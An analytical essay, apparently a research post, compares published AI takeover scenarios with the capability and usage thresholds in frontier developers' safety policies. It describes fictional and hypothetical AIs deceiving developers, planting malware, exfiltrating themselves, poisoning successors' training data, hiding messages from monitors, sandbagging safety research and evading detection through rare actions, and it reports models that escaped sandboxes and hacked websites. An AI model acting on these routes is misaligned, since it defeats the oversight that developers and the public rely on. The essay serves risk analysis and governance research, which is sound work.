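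A tester could easily see Alex's skill at research, since Magma is deliberately developing it. Alex's intentions would be much harder to see, because it passes every safety test in the laboratory. If Magma caught it trying to seize control, the obvious response would be to penalise the attempt in training, which could teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) gives dates for a similar sequence. By October 2025, a model called U3 writes almost all the code at its developer, OpenEye. It soon runs most of its experiments without a human request, and employees look at 1% of them at most. OpenEye has also stopped having its models reason in words, so nobody can follow what U3 is thinking. In March 2026, U3 plants malware throughout the company's software, takes over its data centres and falsifies the results of research on lie detectors.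 It passes a copy of itself to a spy inside OpenEye, and within months U3 is running in Israel, China and Russia, and on rented computers around the world.

U3 then sets up biotechnology companies whose human employees believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's. It forges intelligence that draws the United States and China into a war and releases several pathogens from 20 airports in the summer of 2026. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive.

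People in this story get many warnings. Early versions of the model fake their results and tamper with their own scoring. A whistleblower goes to the press in late 2025. Competing AI systems later report that OpenEye's lie detectors don't work, and one accuses U3 of hiding its goals, but officials assume that OpenEye's rivals just want to slow it down.

Clymer writes that humanity has already lost by early 2026, before U3 has a usable pathogen. At that point he says his guesses about the rest of the story are probably "wildly off". Even in the story, U3 needs the pathogen only because rival AIs are catching up. Otherwise it could wait for governments and companies to put it in charge. One reader objects that the surviving 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary factories running. If that is right, U3 would need a large robot workforce before it attacked, and in Clymer's story robots don't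 outnumber human labourers until 2031.

In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain automates most of its research by mid-2027 and makes progress an estimated ten times as fast as before. Its staff then find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. Newspapers report this in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the American government comes to depend on it. The AI's persuasiveness helps, but *AI 2027* describes this as fairly easy because people wanted to deploy the AI anyway. The AI kills everyone with a bioweapon only after people have built enough robots to replace them. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its computing power and brings in outside overseers. Both endings start with the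 same model and the same evidence of deception, and diverge because of the committee's decision. A better capability test would not have changed what the members already knew.

The authors describe the scenario as one of many possible futures, but they aim to predict accurately. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without trying to reach a particular ending. Each event is therefore their guess at what would follow from the one before, and they don't claim that a takeover would require that event.

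*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, returns to this world, with two competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. One reader discussing the scenario says the turning point comes when enough military force is loyal to an AI to stop anyone else from taking its resources. Until then, the AIs can build their own chip factories only if people, or another AI in authority, let them. With three companies so close together, a monitor would have to test all their models, and a company that paused after a bad result would lose its lead within weeks.

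### When people hand over the power first

In the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, widely deployed, influence-seeking AI systems stop cooperating once people could no longer recover, and no single system is responsible. Observers might see smaller breakdowns before then, such as an automated company taking its money and disappearing, or a law enforcement system seizing resources when people try to shut it down. But people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never be alarmed enough to pay for a solution.

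In the comments, Carl Shulman complained that readers would overlook the scenario's ending, in which AI systems control armed force that humanity cannot defeat. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the scenario, but he expected the failure to come before an AI army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for people to lose than in a straightforward war. He also wrote that any precise description of the catastrophe was bound to be unlikely.

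Another commenter doubted that the systems would turn on people together, because the most influential ones would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police one another. Someone replied by pointing to China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away at around the same time without especially strong coordination. If the objection is right, this scenario requires an ability to coordinate, which testers could look for. Similar incentives would be enough if the reply is right.

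People may also understand less and less about the systems they deploy. Christiano explains in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who apply AI in a new field today often have to understand that field well, but AI could take over this job too.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers plots led by people, most likely heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies. Humans would hold power after a successful coup, so it would not be an AI takeover, but it could be a catastrophe of similar size. Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025) covers three routes. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. In each case, AI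 removes the need for soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.

Davidson and his co-authors focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. These skills matter most if only a few people have access to them. But the paper also warns about AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leader, and about systems with secret loyalties. A workforce loyal to a leader mainly has to follow orders and do the ordinary work of soldiers and civil servants, so checking whose orders it follows would reveal more than testing its skill at hacking. The paper recommends auditing systems for secret loyalties, setting rules on how AI companies and governments may use their own systems, and buying critical systems from several suppliers.

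The Chilean coup of 1973 shows that a takeover plot can require little new skill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses it as a precedent for sudden loss of control. Six months before the coup, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its vote share from 36% to 44%, but he could do little once the armed forces turned against him. The officers had to conceal their plans, but the state had already given them weapons and a chain of command.

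A human coup could also become an AI takeover. A commenter in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion on the forum LessWrong argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. If it handed power to the plotters instead, that would be some evidence that its developers had aligned it.

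### Comparing the plots

The table below shows how far each plot depends on seven steps. "Essential" means the plot as written would fail without the step. "Optional" means the step appears, or would help, but the AI has another way forward. "Late" means the AI needs the step only after people have lost any realistic chance of stopping the AI. For comparison, the table also includes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because AI replaces them.

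| Scenario | Automated AI research | Hacking | Persuasion | Weapons | Deception | Physical self-sufficiency | Granted authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Essential | Optional | Optional | Optional | Essential | Essential | No |
| Christiano's correlated failure | No | No | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Essential |
| Alex | Essential | Optional | Optional | Optional | Essential | Optional | Essential |
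| U3 | Essential | Essential | Essential | Optional | Essential | Late | Essential |
| Agent-4, race ending | Essential | Optional | Optional | Late | Essential | Late | Essential |
| Sable | Late | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Late | Essential |
| AI-enabled coups | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Essential |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Optional | No | No | Essential | Essential |

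Some of these entries are debatable. Alex could transform the world through biotechnology and chip design without working on AI, but a model able to do all that would almost certainly also pass a test of AI research. U3 and Sable need persuasion because they rely on human workers, though paying them might be enough. Gradual disempowerment needs machines that can do most physical work as well as office work.

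No step is essential in all eight rows, so the table has no chokepoint. Granted authority comes closest, missing only Bostrom's scenario. Pairing it with any step essential to that scenario gives a covering set, a group of steps that includes at least one from every plot. There are three such pairs:

- granted authority and automated AI research;
- granted authority and deception;
- granted authority and physical self-sufficiency.

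The pair that includes deception depends least on debatable entries. People give Sable's copies resources because they are desperate for cancer treatments. If that counts as extortion, granted authority is no longer essential to Sable's plot. Deception comes early enough to take its place, but automated research and self-sufficiency do not. However, deception is harder to test for than automated research.

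"Granted authority" is also a broad label. It includes a company letting U3 run its experiments and a government letting an AI run its army. If we split it into authority inside an AI company and authority in the outside world, every plot except Bostrom's and U3's involves outside authority, and those two both involve automated research and deception. Monitoring two steps is still enough to cover every plot, but one of them has to be outside authority, and the AI company may not be able to see how much authority its customers have granted.

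Granted authority is the only essential step in correlated failure and AI-enabled coups, so the table's other columns together do not cover every scenario. This counts against even the weak reading of the claim, that each scenario needs some dangerous capability but not always the same one.

A defender can reply that no AI seizes power in a human coup or in gradual disempowerment. Without those two rows, deception is essential to five of the remaining six scenarios, all except Christiano's correlated failure. His systems try to look harmless, and he expects them to game any test of whether they "seem nice". If they have to do this to gain influence, deception is a chokepoint for all six AI takeovers. But some of his systems may have nothing to hide until their incentives change. *AI 2027* raises a different doubt. Agent-4 has to mislead people for most of the story, but its deception doesn't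 have to succeed completely, because the committee votes to continue after seeing evidence of it.

### A tracker with four scenarios

TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI progress towards takeover, links scenarios to capabilities explicitly. Two campaign groups run it: the Existential Risk Observatory and Pause AI, which wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems. Its four scenarios include these capabilities:

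- Weapons of mass destruction: situational awareness, long-horizon planning, hacking and self-proliferation, among others.
- Persuasion and manipulation: the same four, among others.
- Self-improvement: AI development.
- Collusion between AIs in powerful positions: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.

Even on a site built to track dangerous capabilities, the four scenarios have no required capability in common, because the self-improvement and collusion scenarios share none. Each of the four does require at least one of AI development and long-horizon planning. The same is true of AI development and situational awareness, but models already show enough situational awareness to have set off an alarm. Developers are deliberately improving long-horizon planning, so whoever monitors it would have to decide how long a plan has to be before it counts as dangerous.

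The scenarios lack a chokepoint partly because of how much of each scenario its capability list covers. For *AI takes over by self-improving*, TakeOverBench lists only AI development, but the scenario describes an AI whose improvements lead to autonomy, resources and influence. The AI would presumably have to plan far ahead to use these, so a list covering every step would probably include long-horizon planning, which would then be a chokepoint for all four scenarios. The shorter list makes sense if the aim is to warn people early.

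The collusion scenario may also omit a capability. TakeOverBench's sources for *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* include research on AI agents that hide messages to one another in ordinary text. Hiding messages is a form of deception, but deception isn't on the scenario's list or the site's main list of dangerous capabilities, although it is one of the nine that Shevlane and colleagues named.

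According to the text accompanying the scenarios, takeovers like these become possible once AIs have certain capabilities. Those capabilities can be enough for a takeover without being necessary for one. The scenario pages list them as "dangerous capabilities required", which suggests that a takeover would fail without them, but the accompanying text includes no such claim.

TakeOverBench also can't provide independent evidence that Shevlane and colleagues' list is complete, because the site's creators started from that list, then wrote their scenarios and linked them to capabilities on it. A scenario that needed none of the nine capabilities would not have fit the scheme.

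### Are these the right scenarios?

Published scenarios differ mainly in how quickly events unfold, how many AI systems gain power and what goals those systems pursue. Speed greatly affects the skills required. An AI that takes over soon after its creation has to be extraordinarily capable because it starts with few resources. One that people have relied on for years may already control factories, money and weapons, so it needs much less skill to take over.

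By this measure, the table contains too many fast takeovers. Bostrom's superintelligence, Alex, U3, Agent-4 and Sable all move quickly, and in each case one system or copies of one model take control. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance before most of these stories appeared. They asked which kinds of scenario would be responsible if AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The average answers were:

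- 16% for a superintelligence that quickly takes over;
- 16% for influence-seeking systems like those in Christiano's second scenario;
- 18% for his first scenario, in which people lose control by pursuing measurable targets;
- 26% for war and misuse;
- 25% for everything else.

The number of scenarios that include a step is a poor guide to how much risk depends on it. Fast takeovers make up five of the table's eight rows, but the respondents gave them only about a sixth of the probability. Those five include all four scenarios that need automated AI research early. If the respondents were right, monitoring only for automated research might cover much less of the risk than the table suggests. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of AI research, so the same respondents might now give fast takeovers more weight.

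*Dimensional Characterization* attributes sudden loss of control to a single AI and gradual loss of control to many interacting systems. Two scenarios fit neither type. In Christiano's correlated failure, many systems cause a sudden collapse, and in AI-enabled coups, people use AI to seize power. Selecting scenarios only from these two types would have left out both, which are the two rows in which only granted authority is essential.

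The paper bases its pathway for sudden loss of control on a single work of fiction, in which a superintelligent AI builds drones and makes biological weapons. It acknowledges that some readers may find the details unrealistic and that other pathways are possible. For this risk, it mainly recommends halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. A halt would work for the chosen story but would do little about a correlated failure among systems already deployed.

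Every AI in the table is broadly capable, so the table also omits narrow systems that rely on a single overwhelming skill. A system that was exceptionally good at manipulation, for example, might not need to automate research or run factories. Adding one to the table could mean that some of the covering pairs no longer cover every scenario, depending on how much authority people had given the system.

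### What a shared step shows

A step can recur in many scenarios because every takeover needs it, or because the writers know one another's work. Clymer thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario reuses the companies and models of *AI 2027*, so it has no row of its own in the table. Yudkowsky supplied an illustration for Bostrom's book and later co-wrote the Sable story. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence that a takeover needs a given step than agreement among people who worked separately.

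Storytelling habits may also shape the scenarios. A plot is easier to follow if it has one main character with a plan, and a secret plan creates suspense. Christiano's correlated failure has no such character or secret plan, and it is also the takeover scenario that depends least on deception. Biological weapons are a convenient way to end a story because readers already know what a pandemic looks like. U3, Agent-4 and Sable all use disease as a weapon, but only Sable's plot depends on it.

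One way to tell whether a step is necessary or just a convention of these scenarios is to remove it and try to repair the plot. Without a bioweapon, Agent-4's successor still has a government that depends on it and a large robot workforce, so the takeover still succeeds, even if people survive. Without automated research, U3 would arrive later, because human researchers would have to do the work, but the rest of the plot could go ahead. Deception is harder to remove. If OpenEye could read U3's plans in early 2026, it would probably shut U3 down, though an executive afraid of losing to a competitor might keep it running. These changes suggest that deception is closer to necessary than the other dangerous capabilities, but they can't show that every possible takeover needs it.

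Scenario writers could also choose their cases more systematically. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compiles a library of scenarios to identify what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. It warns that a poorly chosen set of scenarios distorts any list of capabilities based on it. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States used to prepare for disasters, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of government capabilities was skewed towards terrorism.

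Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes-or-no features for each kind of crisis and looked for a scenario to match every combination. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself. Four of the eight combinations involve no repeated self-improvement. They drew all their scenarios from published sources, so scenarios of losing control without repeated self-improvement do exist in the literature, although not all of them are as severe as a takeover.

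However, the library's features don't include secrecy. Adding it would mean looking for plausible scenarios in which an AI takes over without hiding its aims from anyone. A single convincing scenario would show that takeover doesn't always require deception.

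## How capability thresholds decide what gets tested

Nobody has a complete list of takeover scenarios, but developers still have to decide what to test before each new model comes out. Companies and lawmakers have turned partial lists into rules of the form "if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place." METR, a group that evaluates AI models, helped develop the idea in 2023. One of the people who worked on it with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a main goal was to make companies work on safeguards with some urgency. A company that has promised not to train a model above a certain capability level without better security has a reason to improve its security early.

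Developers assign a team of testers and time in the release schedule to each capability that has a threshold, but they may provide neither for other capabilities.

### From a promise to an argument

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a safety margin for testing. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

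In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. A developer who can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore no longer treat it as safe. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in August 2026, when it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

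Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave up the unconditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists in one column what the company plans to do at each threshold and in another what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second column on its own, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's requirements are also conditional, since its framework lets the company adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

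*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than a commitment nobody will keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Under the newer rules, crossing a threshold mainly obliges a company to investigate and publish an argument. The company doesn't have to make that argument for a danger that has no threshold.

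### What five sets of rules cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for each capability it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it.

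| Capability or condition | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, two levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | No threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI acts without human oversight |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of loss of control | Not named |
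| Persuasion or manipulation | No | No, dropped in 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceiving or evading overseers | Yes, combined with reliance and access | Under research | Yes, exploratory | As a source of loss of control | Yes |
| Reliance on AI, or its access | Yes | No threshold | No threshold | As a source of risk | Developers must assess internal use |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only row on which all five plainly agree. Of the eight published scenarios compared earlier, only the story of Sable required such weapons, while seven required authority that people had granted. Only Anthropic has a threshold for anything like granted authority. Most of these rules began as protection against people who misuse AI, which helps explain the mismatch. A model can supply the expertise that someone who wants to kill many people lacks, but an AI that already runs a government's computers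 has options other than these weapons.

Anthropic tests its models for hacking, even though the cell for hacking is empty. Its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a chapter of hacking tests, separate from the chapter on the scaling policy. Anthropic organises its thresholds by how a catastrophe could happen, so it treats hacking as one of the means a model might use to escape or sabotage something. Zvi Mowshowitz still finds the omission odd. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, he says he understands the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks a developer has to deal with it in practice.

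A "yes" can also depend heavily on how the capability is defined. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling each researcher's output. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double speed would bring a gain of about 81-fold (9²).

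In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace, and AI researchers bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace people would have managed alone, but the company hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might well continue at the same rate. But if the shortage ended, the pace could double without any change in the models. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

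The definition applies to the company's rate of progress as well as to its models. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a tester with access only to the model could not have determined that the company had met the threshold. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, which would regulate the rate of progress directly.

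### Where slow harms drop out

Like Shevlane and colleagues in 2023, the later rules mostly leave structural risks out, though at different points and for somewhat different reasons.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of human influence might meet the last condition, since Kulveit and colleagues think people could not reverse it. It is less likely to be measurable in the way OpenAI wants, which requires a capability test whose results closely follow the potential for severe harm. A test of ordinary competence could not do this, because the effects of that competence vary too much from country to country.

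SB 53 excludes slow harms more simply, by defining a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a *single incident*. Gradual disempowerment, in which a state slowly stops needing its citizens, would not happen in a single incident. The EU Code is the most open of the five because it requires companies to look beyond its four named risks for others that might affect public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These could include gradual disempowerment, but the company decides whether to include it.

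Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a slow loss of control could certainly produce, but none of the company's thresholds covers that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment that Mowshowitz commented on, covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company deals with job losses through its economic research. METR's study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI similarly excluded the indirect undermining of human control, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

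The existing threshold for automated research could still give some warning of gradual disempowerment. A commenter on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the August report, points out that a model able to replace Anthropic's staff could replace workers in many other jobs. Crossing the threshold would therefore also indicate the broad competence that gradual disempowerment requires, at least for office work. But the safeguards attached to the threshold are better security against theft, records of everything that happens in AI development, and checks on the models' goals, none of which would help workers whose employers had replaced them with AI.

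Besides being hard to test for, gradual disempowerment may be left out of capability thresholds because an AI company couldn't carry out the response itself. A rule of the form "if X, then Y" works best when the company that finds X can also do Y. An AI company can block questions about pathogens, but it can't rewrite the tax system or decide how many people a ministry employs. A threshold for gradual disempowerment would therefore have to trigger action by a government.

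### The dispute over persuasion

The companies disagree most openly about persuasion. Shevlane and colleagues listed it as a dangerous capability in 2023, and Karnofsky made it one of his tripwires. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked it along with hacking, weapons and autonomy. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it rated persuasion barely above "low" and the other three areas "low".

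In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it no longer fitted the criteria for a tracked capability. The company said it would instead handle the risk by setting rules for how its models behave, banning customers from using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigating influence operations. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and would be likely to cause severe harm by doing so. It said the change built on its research into how AI manipulates people and how to measure this.

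Part of the disagreement is about whether anyone can run a useful test of persuasion. It is harder to test than hacking, where an exploit either opens the target computer or doesn't. Testers have to recruit people, measure their opinions before and after a conversation, and guess whether the effect would last outside the experiment. The size of the harm also depends on how widely people use the model. If a conversation changed the votes of two people in a hundred, nobody would notice in one household, but it would move a million votes among 50 million voters. A company could reasonably conclude that it will learn more from watching for influence campaigns than from testing the model in a laboratory.

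That answer fits human propagandists better than it fits takeover. A company can ban a customer who breaks its rules on campaigning, but there is no customer to ban when a model acts on its own to talk an engineer into giving it more access. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour do cover that case, but they are an attempt to shape the model's inclinations, and a capability threshold was supposed to protect people when such attempts failed. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't fully solve this problem, because it too treats manipulation mainly as something people might misuse a model to do.

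The EU Code comes closest to the takeover scenarios, because it covers the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it still has to assess manipulation for models it offers in Europe, although its own framework no longer tracks it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic did test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for help with influence campaigns, but it put the results in the system card's chapter on agent safety, where a bad score doesn't trigger anything under the policy.

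### From what a model can do to what people let it do

Anthropic moved towards usage-based criteria after having trouble with a capability threshold. Under its policy in early 2026, it would have had to make a detailed argument about misalignment for any model that could fully automate the work of its junior researchers. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but said in its published history of the policy that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. For that reason, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold.

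Version 3.4 lists dangers under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The entry for misalignment covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a *moderate* capacity for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this entry to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety, and later in governments.

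An invented example shows why access lowers the level of skill that matters. Score a system's capacity for subterfuge, c, and its access, a, from 0 to 10, and suppose that serious sabotage becomes possible when

c × a ≥ 24.

Testers who assume that the system's access will stay at 3 would set the danger threshold at a capability of 8. If the company later raises access to 8, sabotage becomes possible at a capability of 3. A model that scored 5 at release, comfortably below the original threshold, is then well above the new one, although nobody has retrained it.

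In June 2026, Anthropic released one model with two levels of access. It gave Mythos 5, without some of its safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners, and released Fable 5, which has the same weights, to the public with filters that block dangerous work in biology and hacking. Anthropic still judged the misalignment risk to be low, but noted that public release had created new ways for harm to happen. The risks it analysed include sabotage inside other AI companies and interference with government decisions, which the model could attempt only if those organisations used it.

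Stix and colleagues, of the safety group Apollo Research, go further in the same direction. Their proposed limits depend on how critical the setting is and on the AI's access and permissions. An AI that drafts letters for a power company and one that can open the company's circuit breakers may run on the same model, but the second needs far tighter limits. Stix and colleagues also allow for a disaster that begins with a plain malfunction, whereas Anthropic's entry requires some capacity for subterfuge. A system without that capacity would fall outside Anthropic's entry even if it ran a national grid.

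A large advantage of usage thresholds over capability tests is that a model can't lower its measured usage by trying less hard. Permissions are recorded in computer systems that people control. An auditor can find out how many production databases an AI can alter, or what share of its code reaches users unreviewed by humans, without relying on the model's cooperation. An administrator can also withdraw a permission in minutes, while removing a skill from a trained model is slow and may not work. Access and automated research are one of the pairs that, when monitored together, covered all eight published scenarios, provided that access is also monitored outside AI companies.

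That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI or Anthropic can read its own logs, but it may not know that a customer has connected its model to a hospital's drug orders or stopped checking the model's work. Reliance also has no natural unit. Two agencies might send a model the same number of requests, one to polish memos and the other to decide who gets a visa. A manager at the second agency may not know whether the staff could do the job again without the model. Anthropic doesn't give a number for "highly relied on", so its staff have to decide when the description fits.

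Records of access can also be wrong. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in a sealed environment. After that incident, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found a similar problem on a smaller scale. Mowshowitz reports that one of Anthropic's evaluations had given the AI unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents the AI had hacked real websites. An auditor who had read only the specification for that test would have recorded no internet access.

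A model's access can also change on any day, while Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it decides that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If a government put an older public model in charge of its payments, neither condition would apply, so Anthropic would not analyse the change until its next scheduled report, and then only if it had heard about it.

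Someone inside a company can follow such changes much more closely. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to require them across the industry. They would see how an AI company uses its own models, but not what happens inside the banks and ministries that buy the models. None of these five sets of rules provides for comparable inspectors there.

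### Arguing that nothing is missing

A developer that has tested everything on its list still has to explain why the list is long enough. Anthropic made its first extended attempt at this in October 2025, when it observed that its scaling policy had so far mainly addressed misuse by people and published a trial assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relies on two general arguments, that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and that it probably lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage reliably without detection. Anthropic found these arguments reassuring but not sufficient, so it also examined the most obvious ways sabotage could happen.

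The argument from ability was less reassuring about one-off harmful actions than about long covert plans. If monitors notice each suspicious action with probability q, and their chances of noticing different actions are independent, they will notice at least one of n actions with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each action has a 5% chance of being discovered, a plan that takes 60 actions has about a 95% chance of discovery. A model that is poor at hiding things will therefore probably be caught during a long plan, but it may get away with one lie about a safety result. Anthropic has since added a test of whether a model can choose to misbehave only very rarely, which is the skill that would make such single lies dangerous.

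The August 2026 report is much more formal. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe through misalignment, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* groups in pairs:

- doing safety research badly in general, or sabotaging particular pieces of it;
- helping future misaligned models by planting back doors in code, or by poisoning their training data;
- copying itself out of the company, or running secretly on the company's own computers;
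- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Several of these pathways require little or no exceptional skill. A model could follow the first by doing safety research slightly less well than it is able to, while appearing to do ordinary work. To that extent, the list reflects the critics' point that a dangerous act may look like normal competence.

Anthropic then divides the total expected harm from misalignment into three parts:

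H = H(covered) + H(not covered) + H(engineered).

The report divides the risk into three parts. The first is harm through the eight pathways from misalignment that arises by itself. The second is harm from such misalignment by any other route, and the third is harm from misalignment that someone has deliberately built in. Six of the report's eight main claims support the conclusion that the first part is small, and nearly all the test results, monitoring data and experiments are evidence for those six. Only claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", supports the conclusion that the second part is small. Claim 8 deals with the third.

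The report's section on whether models have strong covert abilities is about nine pages long, while its section on claim 7 is about two. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarizes the case for claim 7 as Anthropic having thought carefully about how misalignment might play out and found good answers for every pathway it could think of. That is a reason to trust the answers for the eight pathways, but it gives little information about a ninth that Anthropic didn't think of. Barnett and Thiergart found the same limit in test scores.

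Mowshowitz calls the list useful and necessary but not sufficient. He suggests that Anthropic's success with eight threats would be stronger evidence about unexpected ones if the company hadn't designed its defences with those eight in mind. Researchers likewise judge a model on data they held back during training, because good performance on examples it has already seen proves little.

A company could run a version of this test by having outsiders write new sabotage scenarios after it had finalized its safeguards, and having a panel judge how many the safeguards would stop. If they stopped all 20 of 20 scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share they would miss would still be about 14%, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. That bound assumes that the outsiders' scenarios resemble the real dangers. A very capable AI might think of routes that neither the outsiders nor the company would, and testing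 human ideas can't rule that out.

Anthropic's threat model concerns intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz argues that most of what went wrong at OpenAI before and during the Hugging Face break-in was incidental. The agents damaged part of the company's training process while pursuing other ends. He thinks such damage can distort safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage, and he finds the villainy required by several of the eight pathways almost cartoonish. Anthropic could answer that its claim is only about catastrophes and that this incident was far from one, but its threat model would still exclude a larger accident of the same kind.

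Anthropic's claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is a better argument for completeness. Anthropic defines these capabilities as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on. The claim is a form of the scheming inability argument, with stealth as the chokepoint, so it would apply to unlisted routes as well as the eight listed ones. Mowshowitz agrees that a strong, general version of the claim would help a great deal, but he objects that the evidence comes largely from evaluations, in which a model with covert abilities might hide them. He also thinks some routes would remain open even without such abilities. One is an accident, which involves no plan to conceal.

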